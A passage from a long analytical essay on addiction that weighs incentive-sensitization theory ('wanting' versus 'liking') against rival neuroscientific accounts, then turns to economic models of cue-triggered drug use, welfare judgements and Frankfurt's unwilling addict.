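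One of Heath's earlier patients shows that a person can press a button repeatedly for a reason other than pleasure. The man, who had epilepsy, could choose among buttons connected to different parts of his brain. The one he pressed most made him feel that he was about to recover a memory, but he never could. He found this frustrating, and said he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus.

B-19's pleading is harder to dismiss than his button presses, because he was asking in words for what he wanted. If a current urge is a preference, the experimenters frustrated a very strong one each time they took the device away. But he pleaded during a session, while the stimulation was still affecting his brain. Asking him then whether he wanted to continue could have added little to what they had learned from his button presses. To find out whether he endorsed the urge, they would have had to ask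 him after he had been away from the device for some time, and the well-known accounts of the case don't suggest that they did.

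## People with drug addiction

Heath's patient had his device for only a few hours at a time, but people with a drug addiction may live with an urge for years. Many decide to stop, succeed for a few months and then start again. For most of the twentieth century, the usual explanation was that people first take drugs for pleasure and later keep taking them to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge point out that this leaves a good deal unexplained. Nicotine isn't very pleasant, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse long after their withdrawal has ended.

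In 1993 they proposed the incentive-sensitization theory, which attributes addiction to a lasting increase in "wanting".

### The theory in four steps

First, repeated, intermittent drug use makes the mesolimbic dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people. Many drug effects weaken with repetition (tolerance), but some grow stronger (sensitization). *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2000) illustrates sensitization with rats that had dopamine damage on one side of the brain, so that amphetamine made them turn in circles. The rats got an injection every three or four days and circled more and more over ten sessions. When the researchers then halved the dose, these rats still circled more than rats that had never had the drug. Sensitization is strongest when the injections are widely spaced. Some rats sensitize quickly and others hardly at all, depending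 on their genes, hormones and past stress.

The early argument treated circling, a kind of movement, as evidence of "wanting" by assuming that much the same dopamine circuits produced both. Critics could easily dismiss that argument, but later experiments found that sensitized animals also pursue rewards more.

Second, the change is long-lasting. Rats can remain sensitized for months or years after their last dose, and Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that sensitization persists similarly in people.

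Third, dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking". If it produced pleasure, the first two steps would imply that a sensitized user enjoys each dose more and can manage with less of the drug, which isn't how people understand addiction.

"Wanting" should therefore grow as someone becomes addicted, whatever happens to their pleasure. The extra "wanting" attaches mainly to drugs because the person learns to associate certain sights, places and actions with the surge of dopamine. A sensitized dopamine system reacts too strongly to a cue in the right setting, but it isn't constantly overactive. For example, flight attendants who smoke typically start craving a cigarette on a long flight only shortly before landing, when they will soon be able to smoke.

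The third step is the most open to challenge. The best evidence for it concerns the taste of sugar. The evidence for drugs depends on what people report, as in Leyton's experiments with cocaine.

Robinson and Berridge offer the theory to explain why some people keep relapsing even though they sincerely want to stop, not to explain all drug use. Of people who try heroin, 25 to 40 per cent become addicted, and fewer than 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties.

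### Liking does not have to fall

The theory requires only that addicts' "wanting" for their drug grow out of proportion to their liking for it, which can fall or stay the same. People often describe it as the stronger claim that "wanting" increases while "liking" decreases, as Bauer and Richard (2026) do in *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion-Resistant Alcohol Drinking*.

Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the confusion. A figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in moderate decline, because many researchers believed that tolerance reduced the pleasure of drugs, but the text noted that there was very little objective evidence of this. Users tend to increase their doses, but this may be because they have become tolerant of a drug's unpleasant or disabling effects and can take more of it, rather than because they are trying to recover a lost pleasure.

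The most direct human test, *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder* (King, Vena and colleagues, 2021), recruited 190 drinkers in Chicago aged 21 to 35 and followed them for ten years. The heavy drinkers had 10 to 40 drinks a week and binged weekly, and the others had one to five drinks a week. The study excluded anyone who had ever been dependent on alcohol.

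Each person came to the laboratory twice, once for a strong alcoholic drink and once for a placebo with just enough alcohol to taste right. The alcoholic drink contained 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, roughly four standard American drinks for a 70-kilogram person. The researchers told participants only that the drink might contain a stimulant, a sedative, alcohol, a placebo or some combination. Over the next three hours, participants answered two questions by marking a 100-millimetre line: "do you LIKE the effect you are feeling now?" and "would you like MORE of what you consumed, right now?" The researchers subtracted the placebo ratings from the alcohol ratings, and repeated the procedure five and ten years later.

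By the tenth year, 39 of the 184 people still in the study had an alcohol use disorder, which was mild in 20, moderate in ten and severe in nine. At the first test, these people had liked the alcohol more than the others did and had wanted more of it. Over the decade, the gap in wanting grew, while their liking stayed high.

King and colleagues describe liking as stable, but the evidence for that is weaker. The gap in liking also grew, though not by a statistically significant amount (the p value was 0.10 in the text and 0.07 in a table, against the usual threshold of 0.05). King and colleagues also analysed wanting and liking separately, so they didn't test whether wanting grew more than liking. When they grouped people by how their symptoms had developed over the ten years, the result was closer to the theory. Wanting rose in those with more symptoms, while liking started high and rose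 no further.

Both ratings measured conscious states, and participants said how much they wanted another drink just after having several. The wanting rating is therefore only an indirect measure of incentive salience. The experiment didn't measure dopamine.

In *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, an editorial on the study, Ray, Green and Grodin (2021) add that the participants were mostly white, well educated and not depressed, and that even those with a disorder had fairly few symptoms. Someone who reaches 25 as a heavy drinker without becoming dependent may also be unusually resilient. They conclude that the results confirm the theory for some drinkers but don't refute rival theories.

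Other surveys give mixed support. File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, surveyed 749 adults online, recruited mostly through social media and a Hungarian news site. Those who thought they had overdone something in the past year, such as drinking, gambling or watching television, imagined being about to do it. They rated how good it would feel and how much willpower they would need to resist. People with more severe problems gave higher willpower ratings but not higher pleasure ratings. But willpower is an odd measure of "wanting", since people who see no reason to resist may not know how much they would need. File and colleagues also cite earlier questionnaires in which both wanting and liking rose with amphetamine dependence and with how much alcohol people drank.

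### Drug-taking and reported pleasure

Cocaine users in Fischman and Foltin's study kept choosing a low dose even though they reported no pleasure from it. Lamb and colleagues ran a similar experiment with morphine and concluded that people's willingness to work for the drug did not appear to depend on liking it or feeling euphoric.

With larger doses, people do feel something, but how much they enjoy a drug still doesn't predict very well how much they take. Robinson and Berridge's 2000 review describes an experiment in which cocaine users took pergolide, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. They reported less of a high from cocaine but gave higher ratings to the statement "I want cocaine", and they took exactly as much as before. In another experiment, a drug called ABT-431 halved some of the effects users reported from cocaine, again without changing how much they took. When researchers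 compared snorted with injected heroin, doses that people would work equally hard for produced very different ratings of how high they felt.

The pergolide result makes it hard to find a single measure of what cocaine was worth to these users, because one rating fell, another rose and their behaviour stayed the same.

### Withdrawal and distress

The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues argue that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to stop feeling bad. Their account builds on an older idea called opponent-process theory. A drug produces a pleasant reaction, and the brain counters it with an unpleasant one that restores the balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, so the user gets less pleasure while the drug is working and feels worse when it wears off. Koob attributes the unpleasant reaction largely to corticotropin-releasing factor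 (CRF), a chemical messenger that the brain releases under stress.

Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal or relieve distress, but they deny that this is the core of addiction. A study of cocaine users over 28 days without the drug found no lasting disturbance of mood. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal, yet people don't take them compulsively. Taking a drug often makes users crave more of it, just when withdrawal should be weakest. Similarly, when rats have stopped pressing a lever for heroin, a small injection of heroin restarts the pressing more effectively than an opioid blocker that brings on signs of withdrawal.

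Even CRF may not always mean distress. The amygdala releases it in response to food as well as stress, and rats will seek out stimulation of CRF in some brain regions.

This is a strong case that someone can be addicted without being in distress. It doesn't show how much drug-taking is due to distress, and that share may be large among the severely ill people missing from the Chicago study. The two accounts are also hard to separate because opioid withdrawal makes drug cues more attractive. Someone who takes heroin during withdrawal may be seeking relief, responding to the cues' stronger attraction, or both.

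If heroin ends a person's withdrawal, their choice to take it may accurately reflect how much better they will feel for the next few hours. Researchers who measured how much the person values heroin by asking about euphoria would miss that benefit.

### Habit

The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking one. He was so used to lighting up after eating that he had done so without noticing.

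Barry Everitt, Trevor Robbins and their colleagues argue that drug-taking becomes habitual as addiction develops. They define a habit as an action that continues after its outcome has lost its value. They link this change to a shift of control towards the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the dorsal striatum. Robinson and Berridge reply that an action might continue for other reasons, including very strong "wanting". Activity in the dorsolateral striatum isn't proof of a habit either, since damage there reduces the motivation that reward cues produce.

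An ordinary habit also doesn't feel compulsive. To explain why addiction does, Everitt and colleagues proposed that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. If that means the person is intensely motivated, the theory comes close to incentive sensitization. Robbins has resisted this reading and compared the urge to a tic in Tourette's syndrome. But it is hard to see buying heroin as an involuntary tic, because people who need a drug every day have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate, and the problem is a little different each time.

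That objection is convincing about how people get hold of drugs, but less so about the last step, when the cigarette is already within reach. Robinson and Berridge allow that people may "want" to perform the familiar action as well as to have the drug, though Guthrie apparently didn't notice he was performing it. An observer who counted Guthrie's cigarettes to measure how much he valued smoking would have included at least one that he had meant to avoid.

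### Too little dopamine or too much

Nora Volkow and others have argued that addicted people have an underactive dopamine system, which dulls their pleasure. Part of the evidence is PET scans showing fewer D2 dopamine receptors in people with addictions. If they are right, their finding seems to contradict a theory based on excessive reactions to dopamine.

Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause the loss of receptors, since neurons can reduce their receptors when dopamine levels are high. Some studies find no loss, and those that do often find that drug cues still produce unusually strong brain responses in the same people.

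They also argue that laboratory settings may hide sensitization. Cocaine users don't associate a hospital scanner with cocaine, and in rats, a setting not associated with the drug can suppress a sensitized response. Cocaine users showed a sensitized release of dopamine when researchers let them prepare the drug with their own equipment, but not in a study without the equipment.

The explanation is plausible, but it lets supporters of the theory blame the setting whenever the expected response doesn't appear. In a fair test, researchers would scan the same people with and without their usual surroundings, having predicted the difference in advance.

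The two sides of the disagreement are partly describing different things, since someone could have low dopamine function most of the time and still react strongly to a particular cue. Volkow's own group found that cocaine users who released more dopamine in the dorsal striatum when they saw drug cues also reported more craving, and suggested that this dopamine was involved in desire. The claim that less dopamine means less pleasure is harder to defend, because pleasure in food seems to require little dopamine.

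### Choice and compulsion

The psychologist Gene Heyman and other critics argue that people with an addiction choose to take drugs as they choose anything else. Users often cut down when the price rises or a threat is serious enough, and many eventually quit. If the critics are right, an observer could infer a user's preferences from their behaviour, as they could anyone else's.

Robinson and Berridge accept that people with addiction still choose, and still respond to rewards and punishments. They propose that addiction can nevertheless be a "motivational compulsion", an urge that a person may resist many times but that eventually prevails by influencing the choice itself. This differs from Aristotle's example of compulsion, a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to what happens.

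Repeated urges can make relapse likely even when a person is very likely to resist each one. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge has about a 37 per cent chance of resisting 100 separate urges (0.99^100). They would probably relapse at some point, even though each refusal would look like good evidence of self-control.

Robinson and Berridge compare the urge to take drugs to severe hunger. Starving people think and dream about food, and find it nearly irresistible when it is in front of them. The comparison makes the experience easier to understand, but nobody would conclude that starving people's urge to eat exaggerates what food is worth to them. The strength of an urge is therefore not enough to show that addiction has distorted a choice. That requires some idea of what the person would have chosen without the distortion.

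Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call compulsive, but there is also the factual question of whether cues can keep someone taking a drug when the experience gets worse. Bauer and Richard tested this in ten rats by adding bitter quinine to alcohol. The rats had learned that putting their noses into an opening earned them a small portion of alcohol during white noise but nothing during a tone. With the smallest portions, even the highest concentration of quinine did not reduce their drinking.

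The researchers then increased the portions and compared how much the rats drank in this task with how much they drank from a bottle in the home cage, where no signal came before the alcohol. At the highest concentration of quinine, intake fell by about 50 percentage points in the task and about 90 in the home cage. A rat that tolerated quinine well in one place did not necessarily do so in the other.

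Bauer and Richard conclude that the cues made the rats drink despite the taste. They are probably right, but the two situations differed in other ways. In the task, the rats had to earn the alcohol in separate portions. The home-cage test also came last, after two rounds of quinine, so the rats may have learned to avoid it. Bitterness also spoils the taste of alcohol but not necessarily its effects, so a rat that kept drinking might have "wanted" alcohol more, or might have put up with the taste to get drunk. The rats that kept returning to a painful rod are a clearer case of "wanting" something unpleasant, though the cause was a laser in the amygdala, not a drug.

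Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, call incentive sensitization useful but incomplete. They think the problem may lie in what normally stops people from pursuing a goal. A little frustration makes people try harder, but a lot usually makes them give up. They suggest that repeated drug use makes some people less likely to give up, so they keep searching after they lose their supplier or the price soars, even though they feel as frustrated as anyone. They acknowledge that no research has tested this directly. If they are right, an unusual willingness to pay for a drug might come more from a failure to give up than from an unusually strong pull toward the drug.

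### Does the theory apply to opioids?

Most of the original evidence for incentive sensitization came from studies of amphetamine and cocaine, which act directly on dopamine. David Nutt, Aldo Badiani and others doubt that dopamine matters much in addiction to heroin and other opioids. If they are right, the theory doesn't explain addiction to some of the most dangerous drugs.

The critics rely partly on PET scans. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. When neurons release dopamine, it competes for those receptors, so less of the tracer attaches. In one study, people addicted to heroin were injected intravenously with 50 milligrams of the drug. They felt euphoric, but the scan showed no change in dopamine. A second study by the same group also found no change, even when people expected heroin. Cues that made heroin users crave the drug didn't trigger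 a detectable release of dopamine either, although such cues do in cocaine users.

In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) answer by citing two studies with positive results. Remifentanil, a synthetic opioid, increased dopamine in the ventral striatum of healthy people and of people dependent on alcohol. Morphine reduced tracer binding by 8 to 9 per cent in people who had used opioids but were not dependent on them.

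Critics have called that reduction very small, but the scans are insensitive enough that they could miss a sizeable change in dopamine. In an experiment with amphetamine, the percentage rise in dopamine was about 44 times the percentage fall in binding. At that ratio, a fall of 8 to 9 per cent would mean that dopamine rose by 350 to 400 per cent. Nobody knows whether the ratio is the same for morphine.

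The participants in the two negative studies had used heroin for about ten years, and the researchers scanned them 24 hours after their last dose of methadone, a long-acting opioid used in treatment. Robinson and Berridge argue that tolerance and withdrawal can hide sensitization at that stage. Similarly, researchers at first found no sensitization in rats that gave themselves cocaine for six hours or more a day, but others found it when they tested such rats 30 days after the cocaine stopped.

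Many animal experiments show that morphine, heroin and fentanyl make dopamine neurons more active or raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The results are less consistent when rats give themselves heroin. In one experiment, the first injection of each day raised dopamine, and this rise grew over successive days, as expected with sensitization. Later injections on the same day briefly lowered dopamine before it rose again.

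Brain imaging in people also gives some support. In heroin users, drug-related pictures produced stronger responses in the nucleus accumbens than pictures of tasty food, while in people who didn't use heroin, the food pictures produced the stronger responses. However, the scans measured blood flow, not dopamine.

Badiani has also found that people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine in more stimulating places. Robinson and Berridge accept this but reply that it doesn't explain why some users of either drug become unable to stop.

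Opioids probably do release dopamine in people. Whether sensitized dopamine responses drive opioid addiction is much less certain, because the scans that detected no release were of people with addiction, whom the theory is meant to describe. Robinson and Berridge predict that opioid cues should release more dopamine in people with a persistent addiction than in casual users, and comparing the two groups would be a much better test than anything done so far. The failure to detect dopamine also fits their view that dopamine isn't what makes drugs pleasant, since heroin made people euphoric without any measurable rise in dopamine.

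### "Wanting", liking and the worth of a drug

Drug cues and craving help predict what someone with an addiction will do. A meta-analysis cited by Robinson and Berridge found that a one-unit increase in measures of either was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse.

How strongly a person with an addiction wants a drug is a poor guide to what the drug is worth to them. If sensitization makes people want a drug more without making it more pleasurable, an observer who judges its worth by how much they want it will overestimate it, and the error will grow as the addiction develops. The estimate will also depend on the person's situation. A smoker on a transatlantic flight would seem to care little about cigarettes over the ocean and a great deal about them on landing. Some of the clearest evidence of overestimation comes from users who return to a drug after sincerely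 deciding to give it up.

Asking people how much they liked the drug, instead of how much they wanted it, would have done very little to correct the error in the Chicago study. The people who developed an alcohol use disorder liked the effect of alcohol more than the others did at the start, and they still did ten years later. Someone who went only by what they liked might well have served them more alcohol. Their ratings of the pleasure may have been accurate, but they gave them during the three hours after a drink, so the ratings could not include a hangover, a missed day of work or an argument at home the next evening.

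King and colleagues also recorded whether people had sought help or advice about their drinking, or had seriously considered doing so. In the group with a disorder, 49 per cent had, compared with 8 per cent of the others. So about half of the group with a disorder had begun to see their drinking as a problem, even though the group still liked alcohol and wanted more of it than ever. We can't tell from their ratings whether the other half were content with how much they drank or had never thought about it.

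## The economists' model of cue-triggered drug use

Economists have a standard way of deciding what people such as the Chicago drinkers prefer, which is to look at what they choose.

In *From neuroscience to public policy*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2005) trace this method to two principles. The first, individual sovereignty, is that each person is the best judge of whether a policy leaves them better off. The second, revealed preference, is that people's choices show what they judge to be better. By this principle, someone who drinks Coke when they could have had Pepsi likes Coke better. Economists tend to trust choices more than what people say, because people may not tell the truth. Pornography accounts for a large share of internet use, for example, but few people publicly admit to enjoying it.

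On this view, someone who buys heroin prefers it, with all its risks, to whatever else the money would have bought. Hang-gliding is dangerous too, and governments generally let people decide whether the thrill is worth it. A government might still warn people about risks they don't know of, or tax a drug because its users harm others. It would have no reason to protect well-informed users from their own choices.

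### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy gave the strongest version of this view. They claimed that even severe addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict follows a consistent plan to maximize utility over a lifetime.

In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on how much of the drug they are using, what else they consume and a "stock" of past use. Each dose adds to the stock, which shrinks when the person stops. With a harmful drug, a larger stock makes the person worse off but can make the next dose worth more.

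Suppose a woman who has never smoked has a well-being of 10 on a day without cigarettes and 11 on a day with them. After years of smoking, the figures are 4 and 8. She is worse off than before whether she smokes or not, but smoking now raises her well-being by 4 instead of 1. If a day's cigarettes cost her the equivalent of 2 units of well-being, she would not have bought them at first but will now.

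A rational smoker includes in that cost both the shop price and the harm to her future health and earnings, and the harm may rise as the stock grows. She is at risk of addiction only if the benefit of another cigarette rises faster than its full cost. People who care little about the future are more at risk because they give the later harm less weight.

Becker and Murphy answer the objection that real addicts are often miserable. People may start using a drug heavily because of a divorce or a death, and by the time the crisis has passed, their stock of past use may be large enough to keep them using it. They are unhappy, but would be unhappier without the drug. The model also accounts for people who stop abruptly. When present and future use strongly reinforce each other, someone who plans to use little in future has much less reason to use the drug today.

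Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently greater than the short-term drawbacks, and failed attempts to quit are experiments with methods that didn't work.

Some evidence suggests that smokers plan ahead. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* criticises earlier tests as fragile but reports a better one, using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet introduced. Consumption dropped after states announced a future tax rise. This is hard to explain if smoking is purely compulsive, but it doesn't show that smokers are content to smoke, because someone who expected to lose control next month would also have a reason to prepare.

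The theory has more trouble explaining why some people deliberately remove their own options. Some recovering alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink, and some drug users admit themselves to locked clinics because they expect cravings and don't trust themselves to resist. In standard economic theory, an extra option can't make anyone worse off, since a person who doesn't want it can ignore it.

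### Four kinds of utility

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, which is now called experienced utility. Modern economists usually mean decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in choice. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue that both meanings are useful. They add remembered utility, which is how good or bad an outcome seems afterwards, and predicted utility, which is how good or bad the person expects it to feel.

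They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

People with normal memories can make similar errors. In one experiment, 32 people held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, but 22 of the 32 chose to repeat the longer one.

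According to Kahneman and colleagues, people seem to judge an episode by averaging its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among the 21 people whose pain fell noticeably as the water warmed, the average pain rating, on a scale from 0 to 14, was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, they would have remembered the 60-second trial as 8.5 and the 90-second trial as (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5. Seventeen of the 21 chose the 90-second trial.

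Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up how someone feels over the whole of an experience, so that duration counts. By this standard, a short high may not make up for a long period of mild misery, however well the person remembers the high. They suspect that some addicts don't regret their addiction partly because people overlook duration when they look back. They offer no direct evidence for this, but if they are right, even someone who calmly judges their years of drug use may be relying on a misleading memory.

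Their method applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility relevant, and they do not claim that pleasure is always the right measure of a good outcome. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) later explored using experienced utility instead of decision utility in economic appraisal, partly because people underestimate how well they will adapt to new circumstances.

### "Wanting" as decision utility

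*Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) connects these terms with the neuroscience by treating "wanting" as a form of decision utility and "liking" as experienced utility.

They also use the terms to define irrational choice. A choice is irrational when its decision utility is greater than its predicted utility, meaning that the person chooses something more readily than their expectation of liking it would justify. Someone who books a holiday expecting to love it and then hates it has made a rational choice based on a wrong prediction. A drug cue could make a choice irrational by raising "wanting" without changing how much the person expects to like the drug.

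One of their examples is a woman with an electrode deep in her brain. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. The stimulation gave her erotic feelings, but also anxiety and extreme thirst. Berridge and Aldridge think it produced "wanting" without "liking", although the erotic feelings may well have been somewhat pleasant. They acknowledge that an electrode might also create a false expectation of pleasure each time. If that happened to her, her choices were rational by their definition, however badly they turned out. The records don't include what she expected.

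"Wanting" and "liking" correspond only loosely to decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility covers everything that affects a choice, including prices, habits and conscious plans, while "wanting" is only one influence. A smoker who throws away a full packet has shown that keeping it had less decision utility than discarding it, but may still "want" a cigarette badly. "Liking" is also narrower than experienced utility, because it covers only the immediate reaction. A drinker could "like" every glass and still find the evening and the next morning unpleasant on balance.

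### Hot and cold states

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) built a model of addiction on three premises: that addicts' drug use is often a mistake, that experience with a drug sensitizes people to cues that trigger mistaken use, and that addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it.

In a "cold" state, people choose what they prefer. They decide whether to use the drug and how to spend their time, for example at parties where the drug is available, at home or in rehabilitation. Cues may then put them into a "hot" state, in which they always use the drug, even if they had planned not to. The risk of entering the hot state is greater at parties and grows with past use.

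Bernheim and Rangel express the cold person's problem as an equation. Apart from the limits at the lowest and highest levels of addiction, and with γ again as the discount factor, it is:

V(s) = max { u + σb + γ[(1 − σ)V(s − 1) + σV(s + 1)] }

V(s) is the highest value a person at addiction level s can expect from now on. u is the value of the chosen way of living, and b is the immediate benefit of using the drug, minus the cost of buying it. σ is the probability of using the drug in this period, which is 1 for someone who plans to use it, 0 for someone in rehabilitation and usually between the two for someone trying to abstain. Using the drug moves the person up one addiction level, and abstaining moves them down one. "Max" means that the person picks the plan with the highest total.

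The benefit b is the same whether the person planned to use the drug or a cue triggered the use. People in the model can therefore enjoy the drug in the hot state, and their mistake is to take it when the enjoyment isn't worth the later harm.

A two-week example shows how this can mislead an observer. Suppose a week's supply of a drug gives a man pleasure worth $30 and costs $20, so b is $10. If he uses it this week, poor health will do him $25 worth of harm next week, and there are no later effects. With a γ of 0.9, that harm counts as $22.50 now, so using the drug leaves him $12.50 worse off. At a party, he has a 60 per cent chance of entering the hot state. Staying at home halves that risk but means giving up $2 worth of fun, and rehabilitation removes the risk but costs $10.

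| Plan | σ | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the party and use the drug | 1 | 10 − 22.50 | −$12.50 |
| Go to the party and try to abstain | 0.6 | 0.6 × (−12.50) | −$7.50 |
| Stay at home and try to abstain | 0.3 | −2 + 0.3 × (−12.50) | −$5.75 |
| Enter rehabilitation | 0 | −10 | −$10.00 |

The man stays at home, but about three in ten men like him will use the drug anyway. An economist who sees those three buy it, and assumes they have allowed for the harm, will conclude the pleasure is worth at least $42.50 to them, when it is worth $30. If the price rose to $100, men in the hot state would still buy the drug, and the economist's estimate would rise to at least $122.50.

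The economist could avoid this error by noticing that the men also gave up a party, which suggests they would rather not use the drug. But that choice has other explanations. In the "temptation" theory of the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, resisting temptation is itself unpleasant. A man might skip the party to avoid having to resist, and still prefer the drug once it was in front of him.

Bernheim and Rangel concede that they know of no objective way to count mistakes from choices alone, because one can always insist that people prefer whatever they choose. They suggest also using what people say they intend to do. If many smokers who resolve to quit for good are smoking again within a week, that gives some idea of how often cues lead them to act against their plans. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior*, a later formal model, also combines choices with other evidence.

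Bernheim and Rangel used the full model to simulate drug users over 2,000 periods of about a week each. With a heroin-like drug, the risk of cue-triggered use rose to as much as 80 per cent a week. Lightly addicted users went to parties. As their addiction grew, they began to stay at home and then to enter rehabilitation, but most of those with very severe addictions had given up trying to abstain. These users took the drug deliberately, so in the model their use was a rational choice, while a less addicted person's relapse could be a mistake, and someone who saw only the two purchases could not tell which was which.

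### Why call it a mistake?

Bernheim and Rangel argue that cue-triggered drug use is a mistake. They start from a fast, simple system in the brain that learns to forecast near-term pleasure, which they identify, at least in part, with the mesolimbic dopamine system. For ordinary goods, they argue, its forecasts roughly match the pleasure that follows. Addictive drugs act on dopamine directly, so the system learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers, and someone who acts on the forecast is acting on false information.

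They compare this to American visitors in London who look left before crossing and step in front of traffic coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that the visitors wanted to be hit.

The comparison works because everyone knows the visitors wanted to cross safely. A recording of their brains would be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that. Similarly, a brain recording might show that a drug cue produces a dopamine response out of proportion to the pleasure the drug gives, but that is an error only if the response should match the pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel assume it should, because they take people to be trying to get the best experiences they can.

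This assumption may be reasonable, but it is the kind of value judgement that Kahneman and colleagues were careful to state separately. Bernheim and Rangel say that they group addiction with psychosis and eating disorders, rather than with musical taste, because of "hard scientific evidence" and not "subjective normative standards", but they need both to justify the grouping.

"Wanting" is also probably not a forecast. Bernheim and Rangel cite Berridge and Robinson's work, but the forecasting system in their own model is closer to the prediction-error account of dopamine. The salt-deprived rats were attracted to a lever that had only ever been followed by something disgusting, so the attraction was not simply a learned forecast. If "wanting" is an urge, like hunger, it can be stronger than is good for someone without being a false forecast.

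Berridge and Aldridge's definition avoids this problem, because it compares a choice with what the person expects. Bernheim and Rangel quote a case that fits the definition well, a man who rushed out to find heroin while knowing that doing so was disastrous. His own judgement is much better evidence of a mistake than his dopamine level would be. But the definition doesn't cover people who wrongly expect the drug to be wonderful.

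Many cue-triggered choices are not mistakes. The smell of fresh bread may draw someone into a bakery, where they buy a loaf, enjoy it and are glad they went in. Bernheim and Rangel agree that gut reactions often lead to good choices, and they cite evidence that people with damage to the forecasting system struggle with even simple decisions. Their model can also account for the bread, since the customer would have bought it in a cold state too. Buying bread and buying heroin may both involve a cue and dopamine, but the relevant difference is whether the person would agree with the choice in a cold state.

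It is still unclear why the cold preference should count for more. Calm people get things wrong too. Kahneman and colleagues describe experiments in which participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week. Dopamine also affects calm judgement, since levodopa raised people's expectations of their holidays. Someone might calmly resolve never to drink again, be tempted into a glass of wine with friends, and have good reason to be pleased about it. Bernheim and Rangel's model would count that drink as a mistake, because it treats the cold preference as correct.

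Bernheim and Rangel worry that abandoning revealed preference would let governments condemn people's reading, religion or sexuality as contrary to their "true" interests. Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder because it departed from a norm, without good evidence that anything had gone wrong in how people made decisions. Bernheim and Rangel therefore want to require strong scientific evidence before anyone overrides a choice. This would help, but it wouldn't prevent every abuse. Better brain data would not have corrected Heath's belief that patient B-19 should be attracted to women, because that belief wasn't about how the man's brain worked.

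### Taxes, subsidies and delays

Bernheim and Rangel think that people use addictive drugs too much, but they argue that a tax can make matters worse. A tax does little to stop cue-triggered use and mainly discourages deliberate use, which on their account needs no correction. It also takes money from people who were unlucky enough to become addicted, when a good insurance scheme would help them. The economists Gruber and Koszegi also think that people use these drugs too much, but they argued for high taxes because they think people give too much weight to immediate pleasure.

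In Bernheim and Rangel's simulations, which ignore harm to other people, subsidising the drugs did better than taxing them. The best subsidy was 11 per cent of the price for the heroin-like drug and 17 per cent for a cigarette-like one. Subsidising rehabilitation also helped, at 12 per cent of its cost for the heroin-like drug and 35 per cent for the cigarette-like one. When they chose both subsidies together, the best subsidy for the cigarette-like drug rose to 91 per cent of the price, and they could not explain why.

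The economists describe these results as preliminary, and the results give little reason to subsidise cigarettes. In the simulations, demand for the cigarette-like drug hardly responded to its price, which the economists admit is probably unrealistic. If real smokers respond more, a subsidy would increase smoking by more than it did in the simulations. The model also assumes that people in the hot state use the drug at any price, but many people with addictions cut down when prices rise.

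A more convincing proposal is to make people order a drug a day in advance. Someone with a sudden craving could not act on it at once, but someone who had decided to use the drug could still get it. Restrictions on advertising similarly remove cues while leaving the drug available. Neither policy requires anyone to work out which purchases are mistakes. However, a compulsory delay gives more weight to what a person decided the day before than to what they decide on the day.

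The two economists later developed a way to judge welfare from people's choices without first deciding which are mistakes. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This test gives an answer for someone who always chooses Coke over Pepsi, but not for the man in the example, who refuses the drug in a cold state and takes it in a hot one.

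To judge whether a drug user is better off with the drug, an economist has to disregard some of the user's choices, and evidence that a cue has distorted the user's thinking might be a reason to do so. An economist who disregards the choices made in the hot state will conclude that the user is better off without the drug, while one who disregards those made in the cold state will conclude the opposite.

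## The unwilling addict in philosophy

An economist who disregards a drug user's relapses has to explain why the user's preference when calm counts for more than the same person's preference during a relapse. Philosophers have approached this problem by asking what makes one of two conflicting desires more truly a person's own. The best-known answer is Harry Frankfurt's. His *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two men addicted to a drug.

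### Frankfurt's addicts

Both men have the same physiological condition, and both always give in to their periodic desires for the drug. One hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. The other has never considered whether he wants to have the desires he has.

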